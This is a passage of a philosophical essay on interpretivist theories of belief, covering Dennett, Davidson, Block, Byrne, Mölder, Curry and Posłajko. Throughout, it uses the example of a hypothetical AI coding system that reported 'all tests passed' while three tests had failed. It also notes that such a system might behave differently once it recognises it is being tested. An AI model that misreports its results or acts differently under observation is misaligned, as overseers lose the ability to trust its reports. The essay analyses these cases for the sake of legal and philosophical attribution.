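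Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, the printed version of a 1979 Oxford lecture, held that believing something is nothing more than having it among your beliefs in the most predictive interpretation of you. He called this claim perverse himself, since it seems to count far too many things as believers. Anyone can predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excluded the lectern because the supposition predicts nothing we didn't already know. With people, attributing beliefs and desires is often the only method that works, and how well it works is an objective fact. Martians might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone, but Dennett thought they would still miss a real pattern, because countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares. He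 also expected anything predictable in this way in so many situations to need a complicated interior, though he did not insist that the interior contain anything like sentences.

Davidson made an equally strong claim in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge*, an essay from the 1980s. He wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's meaning is "all there is to learn", and that the same goes for the speaker's beliefs. By "fully informed" interpreter Davidson meant his radical interpreter. As Byrne points out, the remark would be empty if the interpreter were already informed about the speaker's beliefs. Byrne also denies that the remark leaves room for beliefs so well hidden that nobody could learn of them, because the rest of the essay assumes that a radical interpreter could know everything the speaker believes.

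### The right behaviour with the wrong interior

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold any conversation without thinking. If a conversation lasts an hour at most, only a finite number of strings of sentences can fit into it, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast. A huge team of programmers records every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To keep the replies in character, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints the next line. After the judge responds, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines.

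This machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He was writing about intelligence, meaning the ability to think at all, but he also held that the machine has no mental states. A coding version would have a stored reply for every log it could receive. If three tests failed and the developers asked how many, it would print "three", because a programmer had once matched that answer to that log. An interpreter who knew only how it behaved, and how it would have behaved in other cases, would have to say that it believed three tests had failed.

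Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many strings. He considers a rough estimate on which 10<sup>15</sup> twenty-word sentences make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his opponents' claim is about the concept of intelligence, so a merely possible counterexample can refute it. This seems fair, and it also applies to Dennett and Davidson if they are telling us what it is to believe something. The counterexample need not worry a tribunal much, because a system that does varied work on a computer of ordinary size must be doing something other than looking up whole replies.

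At a conference in 1978, Dennett made a similar suggestion to Block, which was to count a system as intelligent if it can respond sensibly without searching an exploding number of possibilities. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on how the system works inside. He also found the condition hard to state. A trimmed version of his machine might qualify if a system only has to put off the explosion for long enough, but human brains might not qualify if a system has to avoid it altogether.

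The hollow shell controlled from Mars, mentioned earlier, comes from the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke's *Sense and Content* (1983). The shell is a human body without a brain, run by a computer that contains a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do next, given each possible history and stimulus. The Body, as Peacocke called it, therefore behaves exactly as a person would in every situation. He called it a Martian marionette and denied that it has any beliefs or desires.

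Byrne thinks the Martians are a distraction. If it mattered that thinking beings controlled the Body, the interpreter would need to know whether the Martians could think, which is the kind of fact she is trying to discover. She couldn't find out by interpreting them, because they might be the puppets of Venusians, who might be the puppets of Plutonians. Byrne also thinks our opinion of the Body's mental life should stay the same if engineers shrank the computer and put it inside the Body's skull. The Body would then be a creature with a very strange brain, and it is much less obvious that such a creature believes nothing.

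Some interpretivists keep the strong claim by accepting that Block's machine and the Body have beliefs. They can explain our reluctance to agree by noting that every real device with stored replies soon runs out of them, so our low opinion of such devices may come from how they behave. But this means that the coding version of the machine would have known about the failures because of a match that a programmer made years before the tests ran, which is hard to believe.

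Byrne's reply on behalf of interpretivists is to let the interpreter know about any disqualifying inner facts. She would then know that Block's machine only looks up lines, and would attribute no beliefs to it. This reply concedes that conduct is not enough for belief, even if we include everything the subject would have done in other circumstances. Two systems could match in all their actual and possible conduct while only one believed that three tests had failed. So a tribunal could not rest its finding on transcripts and reruns alone, because someone would also have to rule out disqualifying inner facts.

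An interpretivist can accept Block's argument and still deny, against representationalists, that a believer needs an inner state with the content "three tests failed". The argument rules out only certain mechanisms, such as searching an enormous list of ready-made replies. Block did not require any particular mechanism, and he insisted that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

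The harder problem is to say which mechanisms disqualify a system from having beliefs, and why. Block thought that his machine's processing lacked the necessary richness, but he admitted that he could not say much about what that richness is. Relying on ordinary judgement would be risky. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist, mainly by spotting words such as "father" and printing stock questions about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. An ideal interpreter who knew how the program worked would not make her mistake, but we would still need to know why the program's workings count against it when a Martian's do not.

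### What the formula leaves open

Byrne made the strong claim exact with the formula given earlier, which matches what someone believes to what a suitably informed ideal interpreter would attribute to them. The formula treats belief as judgement-dependent, an idea that Crispin Wright and Mark Johnston had developed separately. Byrne's own example of a judgement-dependent concept is moral goodness. Many people find it odd to suppose that there are moral facts nobody could ever discover. They could explain the oddness by holding that a state of affairs is good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it good.

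On this view, someone from another society who disagrees with the impartial observer is mistaken, so goodness isn't relative to whoever is judging. The observer is also an idealised version of human beings as they actually are, so the moral facts would have been the same even if our moral judgements had been different. Similarly, tribunals could not make it true that more machines had known things by becoming more willing to find that they had.

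An attractive consequence of the formula is that physically identical systems in identical surroundings must have the same beliefs, since an ideal interpreter would treat them alike. A philosopher can reach this conclusion without claiming that a belief is the same thing as some physical state.

But Byrne denies that the formula tells us what belief consists in. One reason is that an "if and only if" runs in both directions. Another is specific to belief. When Ines attributes a belief to Oro, she judges that he has it, and judging is a way of believing, so the second half of the formula already involves a belief. If Oro's belief consisted in what Ines would believe about him, her belief would presumably consist in what a further interpreter would believe about her, and so on without end. The formula might be true of everyone in this series, but it couldn't explain what a belief is.

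This objection seems right about any theory that explains belief by what someone would judge, but it is weaker if the interpreter is only a way of speaking. Lewis's best scheme of interpretation is an assignment of beliefs and desires that doesn't have to be anybody's opinion. Mölder's *Mind Ascribed* also does without the interpreter's opinion, since it holds that to have a belief is for that belief to be "canonically ascribable". Theories like these avoid the endless series, but they have to specify the best interpretation without appealing to what a good interpreter would choose.

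### Believers who defeat the interpreter

Even as a claim about matching, the formula depends on who the interpreter is, and Byrne thinks Dennett and Davidson had different interpreters in mind. Dennett's interpreter uses the unspoken methods we all use on each other, but never loses concentration or misapplies them. Byrne calls her the Homely Interpreter, and imagines her at home watching film of her subject from every angle. She may know anything ordinary people would treat as evidence, such as sweating or reddening ears, as long as it isn't already a fact about the subject's mind. She has to see her subject because everyday methods don't work on a bare list of physical facts, just as a list of colour patches would not tell most of us whether a painting was beautiful. Davidson's radical interpreter, by contrast, could receive all her data in a laboratory and never meet the speaker.

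Byrne's first objection, aimed at the Homely Interpreter, is that a believer might give off rays that confuse any interpreter who comes near. She would get many of his beliefs wrong, yet according to the formula he would believe whatever she said he believed. Asking how she would interpret him if he stopped giving off the rays doesn't solve the problem, because without them his beliefs might be different. Certain beliefs may produce the rays by a law of nature, so that he would lack the rays only if he had different beliefs. Or he may believe, on good evidence, that he gives off the rays, and he would lose that belief if they stopped.

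Other believers might be invisible, too small for any microscope to show, or so large that nobody could see more than a small part of them. The Homely Interpreter could cope with these if we gave her astonishing powers of perception. But she is a believer herself, so other believers could have such powers too. One of them might believe, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is observing him. As soon as an interpreter began to watch, however discreetly, he would notice and stop believing it, so no Homely Interpreter could ever discover that belief.

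Wright had a way of handling cases like this one, which he called a provisional equation. It matches an interpreter's verdicts only to what the subject would believe if the interpreter were present. This deals with the believer who notices that he has company, since he would then no longer think he is alone. It doesn't help with the rays, because the interpreter would still be confused. It also doesn't explain what people believe when nobody is interpreting them, which is most of the time.

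These believers are far-fetched, but an interpretivist can't dismiss them for that reason, because the formula is meant to hold for every possible believer. Something similar to the case of the believer who notices his observer could also happen with the coding system. If investigators rerun the system and it recognises that it is in a test, it may no longer believe it is working for a customer. They might interpret it perfectly during the rerun and still learn nothing reliable about what it believed when it wrote its report. The record of the original session does not have this problem, because the investigators were not there to influence the system.

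### The rabbit that nobody heard about

Byrne's second objection applies to both interpreters and uses an ordinary example. You are walking alone through a forest, thinking about Quine's *Word and Object*, when you glimpse a rabbit sitting still in some tall grass and think that there is a rabbit ahead. You have seen plenty of rabbits, so you don't pause or change your expression. By the end of the walk you have forgotten it, and if anyone asks, you will sincerely say that you saw no rabbits. But when you saw it, you certainly believed that there was a rabbit ahead.

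The interpreter has complete film of your walk, but it shows exactly what it would have shown if you had missed the rabbit. At best she will be undecided, and the formula then implies that it is indeterminate whether you had the belief. At worst she will trust your later denial, and it then implies that you definitely didn't have the belief. Both results are wrong. The same could happen with a belief you took more seriously. You might conclude on your walk that Quine was badly mistaken and be too embarrassed ever to show it.

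The formula might still fail even if the interpreter could look inside your head. Byrne imagines that she knows there was an image of a rabbit on your retina, and even that a light bulb marked "rabbit" lit up in your brain. This might be excellent evidence, but nothing in the concept of belief guarantees that she could tell from it what you believed. If something did, we could define the belief by the light bulb and would not need the interpreter.

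Byrne's reason for saying that you had the belief is that it might have influenced what you did. Suppose that you are helpful by nature and dislike rabbits. If you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, you would have told him where to look. So the interpreter needs to know what you would have done as well as what you did. We could give her a long list of such facts, but Byrne argues that it must not mention beliefs or desires, since there would be no reason to tell her what you would have believed while hiding what you did believe. Real interpreters also have no such list. An ordinary person trying to understand a friend, or an anthropologist among strangers, knows only what observation can teach them, and observation could not have taught anyone how you would have answered the hunter. Byrne infers that any argument for interpretivism based on what such people can find out fails.

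He is surely right that actual behaviour is too little evidence, but it is less clear how much this hurts interpretivism. Brown (2021), in *Interpretative expressivism*, treats Dennett's theory as a theory about dispositions, on which someone has a belief if attributing it makes the best rational sense of everything they are disposed to do. On that reading, your readiness to tell the hunter is part of what makes it true that you believed there was a rabbit, so the case is not a counterexample. This reading conflicts with Davidson's view that belief and meaning are public, because nobody watching you could have discovered that readiness, which here settles what you believed.

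People can find out about dispositions that never show. We know that the salt in a dry cupboard would dissolve in water, because we have seen other salt dissolve and know something about its structure. In the same way, evidence about a subject's inner workings could help an interpretivist work out what the subject would have done. If investigators found that a certain pattern of activations nearly always led the coding system to avoid the faulty functions and to mention the failures when asked, the same pattern in the original session would be evidence that it had those dispositions then. This evidence is weaker than the guarantee Byrne was looking for, but courts don't require a guarantee.

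We also have to decide which imaginary situations count. The hunter is a fair test because meeting him would not tell you that there was a rabbit in the grass. If he had pointed at the grass and asked what was there, you might have looked and formed the belief only then. Questions to the coding system can also create the belief they are meant to test for. If the developers had asked it how many tests failed, it might have gone back to the log, counted, and answered "three", even if the failures had made no impression on it before. That answer would show that the system could find out how many tests failed, but not that it already believed three had.

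Deleting the log before asking might avoid this, but if the system relies on the text of the session to keep track of what has happened, it may also destroy the belief investigators are looking for. A better test would resemble the case of the hunter. Investigators could restart the system from the moment just before its report and give it a task that doesn't mention tests but would go differently if it had taken in the failures, such as choosing which functions to build on. They would be trying to find out what the system would have done in a situation that never arose, and nobody can go back and do that for a walker in a forest.

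To get the rabbit case right, an interpreter has to know the subject's dispositions. But Block's machine has the dispositions of someone who thinks, so an interpreter who knows only dispositions will attribute beliefs to it. An interpretivist who wants to deny that the machine has beliefs but still credit the walker with hers needs an interpreter who knows both what the subject would have done and something about how the subject works.

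### A speaker whose language nobody can learn

Byrne's third objection is that people express many of their beliefs in words, so an interpreter who can't understand a speaker will miss a good deal. If we stipulate that the Homely Interpreter knows the speaker's language, we have already given her some facts about his mind, but without that stipulation nothing guarantees that she can learn it. An idealised version of an English speaker, placed in China with only everyday methods, might never learn Chinese.

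Davidson's interpreter has a method designed for the purpose, but Byrne could not find a good argument that the method must always succeed. He reconstructs an argument starting from a 1990 passage in which Davidson describes language as social by nature. Its premises are that nobody can have a language that others could not come to know, and that our reasons for thinking we understand a speaker rest on observing behaviour. It is supposed to follow that anyone could learn any language by observing somebody who speaks it.

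Byrne finds fault with almost every step of this argument. When we listen to people, we hear them state things and ask for things, which are already facts about meaning and intention. The interpreter may use only bodily movements, sounds and which sentences the speaker holds true, and it is far from obvious that our own understanding rests on so little. The conclusion also doesn't follow. Two people might share a language and know that they do without either of them having learned it, or being able to. Humans do learn their languages, but that is an empirical discovery about humans. And even if every language could be learned from some speaker, it might not be possible to learn it from a particular one, such as a man who has beliefs but hardly ever talks.

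Others have doubted that the interpreter has enough evidence. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* separates Davidson's attempt to state what the sentences of a language mean from his attempt to explain how behaviour could confirm such a statement. It argues that the radical interpreter's data are too limited for her to reach her goal. In 1994 Davidson wrote that he had never argued that every language is open to radical interpretation, only that natural human languages are. Byrne finds this hard to reconcile with Davidson's argument against scepticism, which holds that an interpreter who knew everything about the world would find most of our beliefs true, and so most of them are true. That argument doesn't work unless she is guaranteed to be able to interpret us.

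This objection matters less for the coding system, which writes English, than it would for a system that kept its working notes in a code of its own, if the dispute depended on what those notes meant.

### Weaker claims

Byrne thinks that his objections together refute the strong claim, and he looks for a weaker one. Most of the objections concern beliefs that the interpreter misses. So an interpretivist might say only that you have any belief an ideal interpreter would attribute to you, and allow that you may have others. The cases of the rabbit and the silent speaker don't count against this weaker claim.

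The interpreter can also go wrong in what she does attribute. A woman looks at a cup in good light, agrees that there is a cup on the table, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. It seems clear that she believes there is a cup there. But she may think somebody has set up an illusion, and be pretending to be fooled. This is unlikely, but the interpreter's verdict is supposed to be infallible, so she has to rule it out, and nothing the woman actually does will rule it out. The interpreter must either attribute almost nothing or know what the woman would have done in other situations, so the difficulty about the rabbit returns.

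A still weaker claim is that if an ideal interpreter would judge that something has a mind, then it has one. Byrne connects this with the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to convince a questioner, through typed messages, that it is human. He suspects that the claim could be made very hard to refute, but that it appeals to us mainly because other people so clearly seem to have minds. The claim would be little use to a tribunal, because knowing that the coding system had some beliefs would not settle whether it had the one in question.

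Byrne calls interpretivism "far fetched and exaggerated", a phrase he takes from Dr Watson's complaint about an article in which Sherlock Holmes claimed to read people's innermost thoughts from the twitch of a muscle. Byrne also finds it ironic that Dennett and Davidson both attacked Descartes's picture of the mind as a private stage on which one spectator sees everything. In his view, they kept the assumption that everything in the mind can be seen, and only extended that view to other people.

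The verdict is convincing against the idea that an ideal interpreter could never miss a belief or get one wrong, at least if she has only the evidence that real interpreters have. It does not undermine two things that matter to a tribunal. One is ordinary, fallible attribution. Bowen did not claim that his method of reading the directors' minds was infallible, and a court can be justified in finding that the woman believed there was a cup on the table even though she might have been pretending. The other is the view that what someone believes depends entirely on their behavioural dispositions. Byrne stresses that none of his objections assumes this view is false. Block's machine is an argument against it, but Byrne's rabbit, if anything, makes it more attractive.

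William Child defended a more moderate position in *Causality, Interpretation and the Mind* (1994). He held that thought is by its nature interpretable, and that we can explain what it takes for someone to believe something by considering when others could interpret her as believing it from what she says and does. Byrne came across the book only after finishing his paper. He recommended it as a more sympathetic treatment, but complained that Child's interpretationist takes a bewildering variety of forms and never quite matches the one Byrne was attacking. This is partly a point in Child's favour, since someone can hold that thoughts are open to interpretation without holding that one imaginary judge gets every one of them right.

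Child combined interpretivism with the view that psychological explanations are causal. If a woman crosses the road because she wants to greet a friend, that desire is among the causes of her crossing. Many philosophers had thought the two ideas conflict, or belong to separate ways of looking at behaviour. Child's Oxford dissertation, *Causation and Interpretation* (1989), argues that a single perspective can include both, and that we need such a perspective to understand the mind properly.

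The addition changes what a tribunal would have to prove. Suppose that the best interpretation of the coding system includes both the belief that three tests had failed and a desire to be finished. A natural explanation is that the system hid the failures because it knew about them and wanted to be finished. On Child's view, that explanation is true only if the belief and the desire helped to cause the report. Making sense of the report is not enough, because the system could have written "all tests passed" out of habit while believing that three had failed. It would then have known that its report was false, but this knowledge would not explain why it wrote the report. Investigators could look for the causal connection by rerunning the system with altered logs. But if it wrote "all tests passed" every time, they could not tell from the reports alone whether it was hiding the failures or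 ignoring them.

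## Whose interpretation counts, 2007 to 2026

An interpretivist could answer Byrne's objections to the ideal interpreter by relying on ordinary people instead. But they often get each other's beliefs wrong, and the interpretivist would have to explain how that is possible.

### A dilemma about the interpreter

In 2020 the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko defended a dilemma he credited to Byrne, and restated it in *Folk Psychological Models and the Metaphysics of Belief* (2023). Byrne's formula requires a suitable interpreter, and Posłajko argues that interpretivists have no good candidate.

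If any ordinary interpreter's verdict settled what someone believes, nobody could successfully pretend to have a belief without acquiring it. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, describes George, who wants to impress his new boss, Nadia. He refuses meat in front of her and denounces factory farms, but he doesn't mean it and eats meat when she isn't there. Nadia concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. If her verdict settled what George believes, he would believe it too.

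The alternative is to count only an ideal interpreter's verdicts. George would not fool her, but her verdicts may be very different from any that people would actually give. Posłajko thinks this makes the theory useless, because interpretivists set out to explain belief by how people interpret each other.

A remote standard is the less bad of the two options. Nobody can accept that George believes whatever Nadia thinks he does, but a remote standard is awkward only for someone who holds that belief depends on the everyday practice of attributing it. A tribunal could use that standard as long as its ordinary evidence was a fair guide to what an ideal interpreter would say.

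### Canonical ascription

Mölder had already proposed a standard between these two in *Mind Ascribed* (2010). On his account, a person has a belief if it is "canonically ascribable" to them. Jackman (2017), in *Interpretivism and "Canonical" Ascriptions*, quotes the definition, which has two parts. The ascription must come close to the best possible fit with all the sources of evidence taken together, and if somebody made it, it would not need revision. Mölder lists four sources:

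- the other mental states that we can ascribe to the subject
- the subject's behaviour
- whatever in the subject's surroundings affects it
- the subject's background, including its history, its dispositions and how it and its community use words

The log would be part of the coding system's surroundings, and the system's treatment of the faulty functions would be part of its behaviour. Nadia's ascription is not canonical, because she would have to revise it as soon as she caught George eating a burger. She lacked only information that an ordinary person could have had, so Mölder can say she was wrong without bringing in an ideal interpreter.

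He requires all this because a bare act of ascription could be whimsical. In *Mind Re-ascribed*, Mölder (2018) adds that replacing actual interpretation with possible interpretation doesn't help. Somebody could interpret George as believing almost anything, so without further constraints he would have almost every belief. In a 2025 reply to Posłajko in the journal *Studia Semiotyczne*, Mölder says that interpretation is enough for belief if the word also covers the sources and the work of making them cohere, but not if it covers only the act of ascribing. But in this wide sense, "interpretation" includes the burgers that George eats at home, which nobody has interpreted.

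Mölder rejected the ideal interpreter because nobody could meet her standard, which he thought would make all our ascriptions mistaken. Jackman replies that an ascription only has to match the one the ideal interpreter would make, just as a schoolchild can give the same answer to a sum as a great mathematician. Mölder answers that such matches would be lucky accidents, since she would have more evidence and weigh it better. This seems too pessimistic about simple cases, because more evidence will rarely change the verdict that a man running for a bus believes it is about to leave. Jackman also rejects the ideal interpreter, but for the better reason that nobody can reduce good interpretation to a set of rules, so there may be no single best fit for such an interpreter to find.

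Jackman also points out that Mölder's sources do not include brain scanner readings. Mölder defends a restriction of this kind with two imaginary claims from the philosopher Scott Sehon. In the first, a neuroscientist says that a woman wants to watch a baseball game, although she meets none of the ordinary conditions for wanting to. In the second, the neuroscientist says that a woman who meets all of those conditions lacks the desire because some hidden property is missing. Mölder thinks we could not make sense of either claim. If he is right, a tribunal would not need to examine the coding system's activations to find correctly that the system knew, and an expert could not refute the finding just by reporting that something was missing inside the system.

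This depends on what people count as evidence of belief. Many would stop attributing beliefs to the hollow shell once they learned that someone was controlling it from Mars, so the everyday practice may depend more on what is inside than Mölder supposes. He also allows that the practice can change. For example, courts might come to use neuroscience when deciding whether a defendant had control over himself, and brain data would then be among the sources.

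### The priest and the deacon

Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, tells a story about a Catholic parishioner who has told her Bible study group that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". She also attends mass every Sunday, professes her faith in the creed and never misses a parish barbecue. Her deacon and her priest agree about everything she does, thinks and feels, but disagree about whether she believes in the resurrection. The deacon concludes that she disbelieves in it, and wants to persuade her. The priest thinks that taking a thoughtful part in the life of the church is the surest sign of belief, so he concludes that she does believe, and wants to strengthen her belief.

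Davidson would say that at least one of them is wrong, because only one interpretation makes her most intelligible. Dennett would favour whichever man predicts her better. If they predict her equally well, he would say there is no fact of the matter. Mölder would ask which of them interprets her as a competent member of the community would. Curry objects that Mölder doesn't say whether the community is the congregation, the diocese or Western culture, and these may have different standards.

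On Curry's own view, the priest and the deacon can both be right. People attribute a belief by comparing someone with a model, their conception of how a person with that belief tends to act, react, think and feel. To believe something is to live in a way that fits an actual attributor's model. The parishioner fits the priest's model of believing in the resurrection but not the deacon's, so she believes in relation to the priest but not the deacon. If the deacon later adopts the priest's model, he will be right to say that she believes, even if she hasn't changed and he was right to deny it before.

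Nadia is still wrong about George. Her model of someone who thinks eating meat is wrong includes avoiding meat in private, and George doesn't do that. Curry avoids the dilemma because attributors supply the model but can be mistaken about who fits it.

Curry argues that no single norm governs these models, first because people attribute beliefs for many purposes. They want to predict and explain what others do, but also to judge them and regulate their behavior. A quick stereotype may be enough to put a suspicious stranger in his place, while expressing a personal understanding of a loved one takes a slower and more detailed model. Curry also cites research suggesting that models of belief vary between and within cultures. For example, members of collectivist cultures are less likely than members of individualist ones to attribute abnormal beliefs to their compatriots.

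This evidence shows that people use different models, but not that all the models are equally correct. People also estimate risks in different ways, and some do it badly. Curry answers that a norm can make one model more useful than another without making it truer. A black bear may see a ripe raspberry as a brighter red than we do and find it more easily, but our duller red is not a mistake. The comparison will not persuade a representationalist, who thinks there is a fact inside the parishioner for the two men to get right. Curry partly agrees. He separates the beliefs that people attribute in everyday life from the "cognitive states of belief" that some scientists look for inside us, and he accepts that the parishioner either has such a state or does not. He claims only that the priest and the deacon are not arguing about that.

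### A court and a laboratory

Curry's view suggests that a court and a laboratory could reach opposite conclusions about the coding system and both be right. Suppose everyone agrees about the system's dispositions when it wrote its report. If a developer had asked how many tests failed, it would have answered "three" without rechecking the log. Left alone, it would have kept building on the faulty functions as if they worked.

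The court wants to know whether the system withheld something it could have told the developers, so its model of belief gives most weight to what the system would have answered if asked. The laboratory wants to predict how well such systems work unsupervised, so its model gives most weight to what they rely on as they work. The court finds that the system believed three tests had failed, while the laboratory reports that it did not believe this.

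Curry holds that each attribution is true relative to its own model. He thinks this would follow even if norms helped make attributions true, since different norms would then apply to different purposes. Mölder would be slower to accept this, because he treats a conflict between two ascriptions as a reason to look for further revisions. Davidson would say that the court or the laboratory had made a mistake.

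The court and the laboratory can both be right, because their findings don't contradict each other once each has explained its model. The court found that the system would have given the correct answer, and the laboratory found that it would not have acted on that answer. It seems simpler to say that they use "believe" in two senses than that the system believed in relation to one of them and not the other. But they cannot both be right if they disagree about the system's dispositions. If reruns showed that the system would have answered "none", the court's finding would be false under the court's own model.

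A court is also less free than the deacon to choose its model. According to Curry, people with abnormal models may find them impractical, but their attributions are no less true. So if a judge sincerely thought that a system believes whatever its log contains, she would be right, relative to her model, that the system believed there was a failure whenever its log recorded one. She would still have to check what the log contained. But if a statute makes a company liable for what its system "knew", the judge has to apply the statute's sense of the word. A finding that used another sense would be a legal error, even if it were true in that sense. The court should therefore check which model the laboratory used before it relies on the laboratory's report.

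### Beliefs and boulders

Posłajko accepts that Curry can explain how people make mistakes about belief, but objects that it is no longer clear how belief depends on interpretation. Neither Nadia's verdict nor anyone else's makes George a believer. Posłajko suspects that once interpretivists admit this, they are left with ordinary deflationism, on which beliefs exist simply because people meet the conditions for applying the word "belief".

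He argues that Curry's models don't supply the missing dependence. Someone who thinks that beliefs are sentences stored in the head, or that they are a useful fiction, could also agree that people use models to guess at them. The truth of an attribution may vary with the attributor's model, but that doesn't supply the dependence either. On one philosophical theory, the truth of a statement about the future depends on the context in which somebody assesses it, but it doesn't follow that the people assessing it create the future.

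In *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, Curry (2023) replies that there could be no beliefs without interpreters who have models of belief. He compares belief to being nutritious. A peach would have the same chemistry if no animal could digest it, but it would not be nutritious. Similarly, people would have the same dispositions without interpreters, but there would be no reason to group some of those dispositions together as a belief.

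This is a good reason to think that people need a model to pick out beliefs. It doesn't show that what they pick out depends on them, because people also need a definition to pick out boulders, an example Posłajko had used against Mölder. A boulder is a rock more than 25.6 centimetres across. People chose that cutoff, and boulders are not a natural kind (a class whose members resemble each other in ways that don't depend on how we classify them). But classifying a rock as a boulder doesn't make it that large. If beliefs are like boulders, people settled what the word "belief" applies to, but whether George has a particular belief depends on the facts about him.

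Posłajko develops his own position, minimal non-realism, in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024). As Mölder summarises it, attributions of belief can be true and often are, so there are beliefs. But on this view, beliefs are not a natural kind and don't cause behaviour, and the states we attribute to people who share a belief have no objectively similar properties. What a belief is about also can't be explained in purely natural terms. Posłajko adds that the ordinary concept of belief is mistaken, because people who say that someone believes something commit themselves to an inner state that causes what that person does. He would replace it with a concept that lacks this commitment.

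Mölder agrees with most of this but not with the proposed revision. He argues that if the ordinary concept involves a false commitment, the attributions people make now are false and will become true only after people adopt the thinner concept. He also asks why anyone would keep attributing beliefs that explain nothing. A tribunal might want to say that the coding system hid the failures because it knew about them, but for Posłajko this could not be a genuine causal explanation. Mölder thinks a belief can be causally relevant without being a cause, because a successful explanation of this kind indicates that some process in the brain was the cause. Presumably he could say the same about processes in a network.

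Mölder answers the boulder example by distinguishing between setting the conditions for a word and meeting them. Once people have agreed on 25.6 centimetres, measuring a rock settles whether it is a boulder. But even after people have agreed what "belief" means, somebody still has to fit George's remarks, meals, history and other attitudes into a coherent whole. How these fit together differs from case to case, and nobody can fully state the skill required. Mölder concludes that the account cannot do without the interpreter. Posłajko had worried that a merely possible interpretation is too flimsy to make anything the case. Mölder replies that it is enough for belief, because having a belief is just being correctly describable in a certain way.

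The reply shows that applying "belief" takes more judgement than applying "boulder". But this is a difference in how people find out what someone believes, and it doesn't follow that their judgement makes the attribution true. An experienced vet may recognise that a horse is in pain without being able to say how, but the horse was in pain before the vet arrived. Mölder could answer that pain, unlike belief, has a hidden nature for the vet to detect. That is a better argument, but Posłajko also denies that beliefs have a hidden nature and still sees no need for interpretation.

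It also seems that the evidence about George could fit together best in one way even if nobody ever put it together. Mölder might reply that what fits best depends on the standards of people who interpret each other. This is plausible, but then people contribute a standard and not a verdict, and Posłajko can say that they contributed the 25.6 centimetres too. Byrne would not call a theory interpretivist if it could do without the interpreter. So Mölder has not shown that belief depends on interpretation in a way that Posłajko would have to accept. A tribunal can leave the dispute open, because on both accounts its finding is correct only if the facts about the system support it.

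### Attributions that change people

Victoria McGeer, in a 2007 essay, and Tad Zawidzki, in *Mindshaping* (2013), gave interpretation a different role. On their regulative view, people who attribute beliefs to each other also influence each other to live up to those attributions. Curry lists some of the ways this happens, including imitation, teaching, conformity to norms and the stories people tell about themselves. For instance, a girl who says the ice is too thin and then runs onto it will probably get a scolding. She thereby learns to act on what she says she believes, which makes her easier to interpret.

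The regulative view helps explain why ordinary interpretation works as well as it does. Curry uses it to explain why people like the priest and the deacon usually agree, since social pressure makes people's beliefs and their models of belief more alike. Mölder also likes the idea and thinks it helps explain everyday psychology's hold on us.

It does not give interpreters the power to make attributions true just by making them. Suppose the priest keeps telling the parishioner that she is a believer, and a year later her doubts have gone and even the deacon agrees that she believes in the resurrection. The priest helped bring this about by causing her to change. She had to hear him and respond over time, and she might instead have resented his remarks and left the church. By the deacon's model, she did not believe at the start of the year, and nothing the priest said then made the deacon wrong.

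If Curry is right, though, she believed in relation to the priest before he had said a word to her, because she already lived in the way his own model describes. That is a claim about what her believing consists in, so it doesn't require the priest to have any effect on her. Curry himself distinguishes causing belief from constituting it. He holds that norms have a pervasive causal influence on people's beliefs and on their models of belief, but he denies that norms constitute belief.

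An attribution could have changed the coding system in the same way. If a developer had written "You know that three tests are failing" halfway through the session, the system might have registered the failures only then. This would have helped cause the belief, but it would not have made it true that the system already knew when the developer wrote the message.

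## Interpretivism applied to machines, 1990 to 2026

Interpretivists developed their theories with people in mind, but those theories do not require a believer to have a brain, so a machine could qualify through its conduct. Dennett used a chess-playing computer as one of his examples. Davidson was more skeptical because he thought a machine's written answers were too little evidence of belief.

### Text without a shared world

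In *Turing's test*, Davidson (1990) objected to Turing's proposal that a machine can think if it passes for a human in typed conversation. He argued that a thinking machine would have to mean something by its answers, and that typed text shows only that it can put words together correctly.

The objection follows from Davidson's account of radical interpretation. An interpreter who only receives typed messages from Kurt sees his sentences but not the rain that prompts them. This rarely matters with a human stranger, because she can assume that he learned his words among people who used them for rain, dogs and tables, but that assumption is in dispute when the stranger is a machine. Davidson concluded that she would have to observe what in their shared world causes the machine to answer as it does.

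*Davidson on Turing* (2005), a reply to this essay, traces the argument to a theory of concepts. On that theory, having a concept of something consists in having the right causal connection to it, which Turing's machine lacks. The reply accepts this for some concepts. For example, John can think about Bob, rather than Bob's exact double on a copy of Earth, partly because he has some connection to Bob and none to the double. But it denies that Davidson's conclusion follows. That seems right, since having the concept "three" doesn't depend on contact with any particular object. Thoughts about a particular test log, however, are more like John's thoughts about Bob.

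In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people sending messages along it. Then someone on the islands invents a catapult. According to the sceptics, the octopus can't represent the catapult, because it has only encountered text. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), have no firm opinion about the octopus, but they point out that it could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They also deny that representing something requires direct contact with it. A barometer represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading. Falling air pressure causes both.

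The coding system is better placed than the octopus because it edits files and runs tests, and investigators can open the same files. They can make a fourth test fail and see whether the system starts to write "four". This is the kind of evidence Davidson wanted about what its words mean. His objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on the final report alone, but it is much weaker when a tribunal has a record of the whole session and can rerun the system.

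### Names that models invent

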